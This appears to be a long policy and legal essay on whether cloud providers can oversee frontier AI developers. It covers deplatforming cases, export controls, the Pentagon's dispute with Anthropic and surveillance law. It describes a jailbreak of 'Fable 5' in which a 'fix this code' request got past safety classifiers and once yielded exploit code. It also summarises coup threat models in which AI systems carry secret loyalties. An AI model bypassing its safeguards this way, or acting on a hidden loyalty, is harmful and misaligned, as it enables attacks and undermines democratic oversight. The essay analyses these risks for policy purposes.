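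Amazon has raised a warning about an Anthropic model despite being one of Anthropic's largest investors, so investing in a developer does not always stop a provider from speaking up. But Amazon also develops competing models, so a regulator that receives a warning from it has to examine the evidence for itself, even if the warning turns out to be justified. A provider with no stake in the developer and no competing models would be easier to believe.

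### Would an investor prevent a disaster?

There is a good argument that cloud providers with a stake in a developer are better checks on it than neutral hosts. If the developer's model causes a catastrophe, a shareholder loses money, and a host may face lawsuits, damaged machines and lost customer trust. Microsoft would have more reason to worry about a reckless experiment at OpenAI than a provider with no stake in the company would. It also has more influence, since OpenAI depends on it for computing power.

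A cloud provider that owns shares in several developers has some reason to care about safety across the industry. If an accident at OpenAI led governments to halt frontier AI everywhere, Microsoft would lose money on its investment in Anthropic as well as the one in OpenAI. An investor in OpenAI alone might be happy to see a competitor shut down.

Investors bear only part of the harm, which weakens the argument. Suppose releasing a model early has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $50 billion. If the cloud company would lose its whole stake in the developer and all the business it expected from it in such a disaster, together worth $300 billion, its own expected loss is only $3 billion. A company that expects to earn an extra $5 billion from the early release would therefore gain by allowing it, even though the expected harm to everyone else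 is far larger than that gain.

These numbers are invented, and a provider that expected to be liable for the full damage would behave differently. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so its losses would still be smaller than the public's in the largest disasters, which most worry people who want controls on AI. For smaller incidents, such as a model leaking customers' data, the company's losses may be close to the public's, and its self-interest should be a fairly good check.

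A cloud provider that has invested in a developer could be useful for pressing it to fix dangerous flaws, yet unreliable at reporting them. A provider that discovers such a flaw can ask the developer to fix it privately, which protects both the public and the share price. The provider has much less reason to tell a regulator, especially about a near miss that nobody else knows about.

### Can the customer leave?

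A provider's independence also depends on how easily its customers can switch providers. If a developer can't leave, the provider can ask difficult questions without losing the business, but it also has more power to harm a developer that competes with it.

On December 8, 2026, the European Union designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to fall under that law. The word has a different meaning here than it did for Kraakman. A gatekeeper under the Act is a company so important to other businesses that it must follow special competition rules, and it has no duty to look for misconduct by its customers.

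The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes the two as the largest cloud providers in the EU, with leading positions that have lasted nearly two decades. The Commission found that businesses depended strongly on them and had difficulty switching, particularly because of proprietary technical features, and that large investments in AI were reinforcing this dependence. According to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), AWS and Azure had not met the numerical tests for users and revenue that normally lead to designation, so the Commission relied on a broader assessment of their importance.

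The companies have six months to comply. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that they will have to make it easier for customers to move their data and switch between software services offered on their clouds. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $33 billion for Microsoft. The Act also prohibits gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. That could protect an AI developer that rents chips from a rival, although the Commission is still investigating how well the Act suits cloud computing.

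Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google's cloud. Whether or not the omission makes sense as competition law, it leaves a gap for frontier AI. Google hosts Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, so a ban on Google using its customers' data would be especially valuable.

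Rules about moving data will help an ordinary business more than a frontier developer. An online shop can copy its database to another cloud if it has the right tools. A developer that wants to move a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips available elsewhere. It may also have to rewrite its software, since programs tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs do not run at full speed on Nvidia's chips without changes. The FTC's staff expected the AI partnerships to make leaving harder, both technically and contractually.

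Frontier developers have protected themselves by using several providers. Anthropic has contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Lambda, so none of them can stop its work alone, though losing any of the larger ones would slow it down. This helps protect Anthropic from a rival that wants to harm it. It also means if a provider refuses to host a training run on safety grounds, the work might just move to another company's chips.

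## What have cloud providers done when asked to cut off a customer or a model?

Cloud companies have cut off customers at the prompting of politicians, journalists and their own employees, usually without a legal order. No judge ordered the provider to act in any of the five well-known cases.

| Case | Who applied pressure | Legal force | What the provider did | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
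| WikiLeaks, 2010 | A senator's staff | None | Amazon removed the site | About a day | WikiLeaks did not sue |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon employees and the public | None | Amazon suspended the account | Four days after the Capitol attack | Parler sued and lost the first ruling |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Journalists and Microsoft employees | None | Microsoft disabled some services | Seven weeks | None known |
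| Claude, March 2026 | The Pentagon | Binding for defence work | Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to everyone else | Days | Anthropic sued in two courts, winning one case and losing the other |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Binding on Anthropic | Amazon revoked access at Anthropic's request | About four hours | Talks with officials, and a customer's lawsuit |

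### Three withdrawals without an order

WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, was renting Amazon's servers when it began releasing US diplomatic cables in November 2010. Staff for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about the site on November 30. Amazon removed it the next day. The company denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and not to use it to injure anyone.

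Amazon's argument about injury had some merit, since the cables named people who had spoken to diplomats in confidence. Its argument about rights was weaker, because documents US officials write as part of their jobs generally have no copyright in the United States. Lieberman had no power to order the removal, and prosecutors had not charged WikiLeaks with a crime. The site was soon running from servers in Europe.

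Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, got slightly more warning. Some of its users called for violence around the time of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and a group of Amazon employees publicly demanded that the company stop hosting Parler. Amazon said it had already sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts over several weeks. On January 9, Amazon told Parler it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day.

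Parler sued Amazon, alleging that it had breached their contract and broken competition law. On January 21 a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, because the contract appeared to allow immediate suspension when a customer broke the rules. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

Microsoft moved more slowly against a military customer. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It continued to sell other services to the Israeli military.

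Microsoft said its investigators found support for parts of the newspaper's report in the company's own business records, without reading the customer's data. A provider can therefore confirm some kinds of misuse without looking at content, but Microsoft needed journalists to tell it where to look. Employees had been protesting for months, and an earlier review had found no evidence of a violation. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

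All three decisions rested on the provider's own terms of service. A customer that sues over such a decision can mostly argue about what the contract allows, so it has little chance of showing that the provider judged it unfairly. It may have a better case against officials. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into cutting ties with an organisation because of its views. But a few questions from a senator's staff might not count as coercion, even if the company responds by cutting off the customer.

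### Claude as a supply-chain risk

In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to add a term allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and on February 26 the company refused to drop those limits. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later officials were ordered to remove it within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before given a US business this label.

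In a social media post on February 27, Hegseth had threatened a much broader ban, saying that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all do, so if they had followed the post literally, they would have had to stop both selling Claude and renting computing power to Anthropic.

The three companies complied with the formal designation but read it narrowly. Within days, all three said customers could keep using Claude for anything except defence work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request that a court pause the designation.

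Of these five cases, this one comes closest to providers protecting an AI developer from the government. The providers took fairly little risk, because they obeyed the part of the order that clearly applied to them and Anthropic fought the main legal battle itself. They also had a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do for a smaller customer.

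Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to label it a supply chain risk. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under a defence procurement law. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

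That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The two judges in the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would stop doing something the military needed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract.

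The majority's reading could apply to cloud companies too. Microsoft changed the cloud services it provided to an Israeli military customer that had broken its terms. If it did the same to the Pentagon, the Pentagon could argue that Microsoft was manipulating a product to deny its function, even if Microsoft had good reasons. A company would then have to weigh the risk of receiving the label before enforcing its rules against the US military.

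On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force while the petition is pending.

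### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

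Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described the method in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues but produced repairs when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

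The worry is that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same prompt to find a program's weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. People familiar with Amazon say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

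The next day went as follows (all times Eastern). Most times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

1. In the early hours, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them.
2. At 1 p.m. the government called to say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. A source at Anthropic said officials gave no further details.
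3. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world.
4. At 9:26 p.m. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the text.
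5. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter restricted access only for foreigners, but US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. It explained the decision that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

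Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, allowing a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after it went offline.

### The "is-informed" letter

Most export rules are published and apply to every exporter. The Commerce Department can also write privately to one company, telling it that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because the duty begins when the department informs the company. The letter takes effect without a public comment period or a prior hearing for the company.

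The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters usually concern particular buyers, and public rules often follow. They are useful when a shipment is about to leave and officials do not want to reveal what they know about the customer.

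The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic went much further. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

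The firm also doubts that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. The user gets answers, but the model stays on the developer's servers. The department had advised since 2009 that remote access was not an export, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control such access, had not become law. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

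Anthropic could have defied the letter and argued this in court, but Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. It could also have complied and sued, but that would have been harder than an ordinary challenge to a federal agency, because the main export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. One of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, did sue, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, which may have left a court little to decide.

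The letter went to Anthropic, so Amazon did not have to decide whether it was lawful. AWS cut off the models because Anthropic, which owned them, asked it to. If Anthropic had refused, officials might have turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sold access to Fable 5 through their clouds. Each would then have had to choose between honoring its contract with Anthropic and acting on a legal claim that no court had tested.

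### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a social media post on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. He had also clashed with Anthropic for months.

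The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the 90-minute deadline came without any earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat. The official who spoke to Axios described hours of earlier requests. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model that morning but did not call it a national security matter until the afternoon. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government did not object.

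They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks argued that any jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak did not unlock those abilities. To leave a wide safety margin, it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the classifiers only for harmless requests.

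The best evidence for this is Anthropic's claim that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the test. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who spoke to technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

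Moussouris went further and denied that the method was a jailbreak. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Moussouris argued that developers could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Most had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of their views on export controls than of what the researchers found.

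Moussouris was right about the fix's drawbacks but too pessimistic about how well it would work. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also more often stops people doing ordinary coding and debugging.

Amazon has said the least. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that the company does not discuss the details. This seems to imply that the government approached Amazon, and a source told Politico the same. But people familiar with Amazon say Jassy raised the subject himself. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) found it unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request.

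At least five other companies also called senior officials to complain on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. The published accounts do not establish who they were or whether they had their own evidence. Their complaints would be much less persuasive if they had only heard about Amazon's report than if each had found a problem itself, particularly if some of them were Anthropic's competitors.

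The government may have been close to acting anyway, so Amazon's warning may have affected when it acted more than whether it did. *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, though Anthropic said officials never raised this with it.

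### A useful report and a poor decision

Amazon did much of what advocates of the reporting role want from a provider. Its staff found a weakness in a product made by Anthropic, a customer, and told Anthropic about it, while Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic then changed its safeguards. Amazon reported the weakness even though it is a major investor in Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

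But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and Fortune gives two explanations for its behaviour. Amazon may have been alarmed by what it saw and wanted to keep the government informed, or it may have had commercial reasons, as more cynical analysts suspected. Jassy's reported comment that all frontier models worried him fits the first explanation better, although it comes from people familiar with Amazon. Amazon also sold Fable 5 through its own cloud, so it lost something when the model went offline. There is no public evidence that it wanted the government to shut the model down.

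The June report prompted government action, but it also involved a conflict of interest. The conflict would have mattered less if a neutral party had examined the report first. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could have given the same code and the same request to GPT-5.5 and compared the results, which should have taken hours or days. They eventually tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

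The administration's best defence is that it could not wait. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, hackers might have used it that weekend, and the government could easily reverse a shutdown later. That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a much weaker one for shutting down a model for nearly 19 days when Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use it, especially since Anthropic also said on the first evening that other public models could do the same thing.

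Officials also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for what it added and for the range of attacks it helped with, but fairly high for how easy it was to find, since the key request was three ordinary words.

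The draft also has a conflict of interest, because cloud companies that host Anthropic and compete with it are helping to write the standard for judging their reports. It would still leave a provider less room to exaggerate than it had in June. The Miami Herald argued that if a provider can trigger export controls by calling the Treasury Secretary, it has a new form of leverage over the developers that depend on it. Amazon would not need to make a threat, because Anthropic now knows that one call can lead to export controls.

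The response could also discourage honest reports. Researchers who find a small flaw may hesitate to mention it if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown, and developers may share less with their cloud providers for the same reason. Anthropic, however, promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster notice of serious jailbreaks. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered those plans.

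### No test yet of a training run

In June, Amazon acted without using its control of the chips, which most proposals for cloud oversight would have providers use. Its researchers learned about the jailbreak by typing requests into a finished model, as any customer could have, and did not need usage records or access to Anthropic's part of the data centre. When AWS revoked access, it withdrew two products from its online catalogue and left Anthropic's other models running.

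None of the five cases shows whether a provider would notice a problem with a frontier developer's training run, whether it would stop the run, or how it would respond if it received an order it considered unlawful. Amazon or Microsoft made the decision in every case, and Google joined them in one, so there is no comparable record for Oracle or for neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which depend more heavily on a few customers.

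The public record is also likely to be lopsided, because outsiders notice when a website disappears or a model stops working but rarely hear about a provider that did nothing about a complaint or talked an official out of a request. Providers may therefore resist pressure and overlook misconduct more often than these cases suggest.

A dangerous training run would be a harder case for Amazon than Fable 5 was, because the company's researchers would have no public version of the model to try. They would have to rely on usage records or what the developer chose to tell them.

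## Could a provider that reports to the government still protect its customers from it?

Suppose an American developer called Larch rents 20,000 chips from a cloud provider while suing the Defense Department over a cancelled contract. A federal agency asks the provider for two years of Larch's usage logs. The logs show how many chips Larch used each hour, how heavily it used them and which internet addresses connected to them. They contain none of Larch's code, but anyone who read them could tell when Larch began each large training run, how often runs failed and perhaps when its next model would be ready.

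The provider now has good legal grounds to refuse an informal request like this and insist on a court order. A law requiring it to report on its customers would remove some of those grounds.

### Does the Constitution protect the logs?

Probably not, because under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) summarises the two cases that established the doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court applied this reasoning to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, because the customer had chosen to show them to the bank and took the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it extended the reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

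The Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, and the Court held that this was a search, which normally requires a warrant. It reasoned that the records reveal far more about a person than cheques or dialled numbers do, and that people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard without one.

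In June 2026, Chatrie extended this protection to Google's Location History, even when the police ask for only two hours of it. The majority noted that people treat this history as their own, like their emails and documents on Google's servers, whereas carriers keep location records for their own business. Dissenting justices warned of "seismic" implications for the Fourth Amendment, according to CyberScoop (2026).

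Larch's code, training data and model weights look a lot like those private documents. Its usage logs look more like bank records, because the provider creates them to send bills and run its machines. Larch could reply that the Court protected location records even though carriers also create them for their own purposes, and that a frontier developer has little choice about renting chips. But the Court was worried about records that reveal a person's visits to a doctor or a political meeting, and chip logs mostly reveal trade secrets.

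No court appears to have ruled on such logs. Some judges still apply the third-party doctrine broadly. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to Fallon, a lawyer.

### The statute that protects them now

Larch has better protection under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. A provider may not volunteer a customer's records to a government agency, with a few exceptions, including emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider that believed a customer's model was about to help someone kill people could therefore already tell the authorities.

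An agency needs a different kind of legal process to compel disclosure of each kind of data. The table shows how these rules apply to Larch, and its last row adds a reporting duty of the kind researchers have proposed.

| What the government wants | What it would probably need | How the provider could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's name, payment details and login times | A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval | Argue that the demand is irrelevant or too broad |
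| Hourly chip-usage logs | A court order in a criminal investigation | Point out that there is no such investigation, or ask a judge to narrow the order |
| Code, training data and model weights | A warrant | Argue that the warrant is too vague |
| A short report on every training run above a threshold | A new law, with no order for each customer | Hardly at all |

To order disclosure of the hourly logs, the judge must find "specific and articulable facts" that make them relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The agency asking about Larch has no criminal case, so the provider can refuse. If the agency did get an order, the provider could ask the judge to reduce it because the records were unusually voluminous, which they often would be. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, for example, would record nine readings a second from each chip, or about 15.6 billion a day from 20,000 chips.

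The Act has gaps because Congress wrote it long before anyone rented AI chips. It might not apply to a data centre that serves a single customer, because such a data centre may not be offering its services "to the public". The Act's wording also lets the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Senator Ron Wyden said in *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails*, published by Representative Davidson's office, that only a federal appeals court decision prevented this. *Chatrie* suggests that the Supreme Court would agree with the appeals court, but that case was not about email.

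A regulator cannot override the Act by writing a rule, but Congress could add an exception for reports on computing use.

### What a reporting law would change

A reporting law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it six to three in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The majority reasoned that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, and that corporations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. Both points apply to a cloud provider that must report Larch's name, how many chips it rents and when a large training run began.

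Two justices whose votes the majority needed, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that much more intrusive reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. A rule requiring providers to send the regulator every hourly log would therefore be easier to challenge than one requiring a single page per training run.

Shultz and Miller together leave the customer in a weak position. In Shultz, the Court was reassured that the government would still need legal process to see the copied cheques. Two years later, it held in Miller that a customer had no Fourth Amendment right to challenge subpoenas for such copies. Congress responded in 1978 by giving bank customers notice of many federal requests and a chance to contest them. Larch has no comparable right to be told of a demand for its usage logs.

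The provider does have a constitutional right of its own. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

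Patel would give Larch's provider a strong argument against a law that let officials read its logs on demand. But the government could easily avoid the problem by issuing a subpoena and letting the provider contest it. Judges usually uphold an agency's subpoena if the demand is within the agency's powers, reasonably specific and relevant. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep records, so Patel does not help a provider that objects to that duty. The protection is also weaker in "closely regulated" industries. The Court had recognised only four of these, including mining and firearms dealing, but a government that licensed large data centres might argue that they were a fifth.

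A provider with a reporting duty could therefore still require legal process before handing over anything beyond the required report. But protecting Larch would be harder in practice, for several reasons.

Google moved its users' Location History onto their own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer police demands for it. A provider legally required to keep usage logs for its reports could not protect customers this way. Its reports might also give the government the specific facts it needs to get a court order for the full logs.

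Secrecy is another problem. US banks may not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report, and the law protects them from being sued over the report. If Congress copied this arrangement for compute, the provider could be secretly reporting Larch to one agency while its lawyers tried to keep Larch's records from another. The provider also loses control of a report after filing it. Unless the law limited sharing, the regulator might pass the report about Larch to the Defense Department, which Larch is suing.

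There is some evidence that a company can cooperate with a government investigation and still limit what the government gets. Google received more than 11,000 demands in 2020 for data on phones near crime scenes, and it had worked out a procedure with the police for handling them. In Chatrie's case, officers first wanted more data on all 19 phones they had found near a robbed credit union. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that they settled for nine only because Google insisted. But Google was responding to a warrant in a single case and had no standing duty to report its users, and Jackson thought a judge should have set the limits.

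A provider can most easily report to the government and still protect its customers if the report is short, the same for every customer, and the most that the government can get without a judge. This becomes much harder if the provider has to investigate. If a law required it to search Larch's code, a court might treat it as an agent of the government, and the search would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it.

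### Can US spy agencies compel a data centre to help?

Foreign intelligence surveillance follows different rules. One company, apparently a cloud data centre operator, refused to help the government with this surveillance and won in court. Congress then changed the law.

Section 702 of FISA replaced the temporary law that Yahoo had fought and, like it, let US agencies monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies chose the targets under general procedures that the FISA court approved for up to a year at a time, and companies had to help. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) reports that the number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

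Only an "electronic communication service provider" had to obey. The term already covered telephone carriers, email services and companies offering computer storage or processing to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2022 a company argued in the FISA court that it did not fit the definition. The court agreed, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023.

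The company's identity is secret. The law firm ZwillGen thinks the rulings excluded businesses that can access communications equipment but not directly the communications themselves. *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*, a critique by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says *The New York Times* identified the type of business as a data centre for cloud computing. Many cloud companies were probably covered already, since they sell storage and processing to the public. The gap in coverage may have been for companies that house and maintain machines on which someone else runs the service.

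In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 and closed the gap. The new definition added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. It exempted only hotels and other public accommodation, homes, community facilities and places that serve food. The Brennan Center objected that nearly every American business has a telephone or a Wi-Fi router, so the government could compel a dentist or an office landlord to help. It said officials had drafted the change broadly to hide the kind of business they had in mind.

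Supporters said the government would use the power far more narrowly. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee said it expected the government to use the new definition only for the type of service in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". The Record reported that the Justice Department had promised the same limit.

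A promise is weaker than a limit in the statute, because a later administration can drop the promise. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces a proposal to write the promise into law. The proposal defined the covered companies by reference to the secret rulings, so the public still could not have known which businesses it covered. Congress appears never to have enacted it.

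Section 702 does not let the government target Larch, because Larch is American. But if foreigners use Larch's chatbot, an agency could perhaps order the data-centre operator to help collect a target's conversations, and Larch might never find out. A French developer renting the same chips would be more exposed, since its staff abroad could be targets themselves. "Foreign intelligence" includes information related to US foreign affairs, which can cover a good deal about another country's AI industry.

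Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance orders already in force last until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Companies can still challenge these orders in the FISA court. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target.

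In late November Congress was still arguing over Section 702. One bill would restore it unchanged. Another, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Senator Wyden's office, 2026), would repeal the wider definition of a provider. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Representative Jim Himes, who supports renewal, warned that waiting until next year would produce "a very different 702". *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) argued that mass surveillance was too important to slip into a bill lawmakers feel they must pass.

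### When the government is the dangerous user

Most proposals for cloud oversight assume that the danger comes from developers and that the government can address it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the possibility that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators have had to rely on other people. A president who orders the army to close parliament needs soldiers to drive there, and officials to keep the country running afterwards. Each of them can refuse. AI systems that could do this work better than people would remove the need for their cooperation, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help someone carry out a coup:

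1. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
2. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that many institutions then adopt. It would behave normally until that person needed it.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons.

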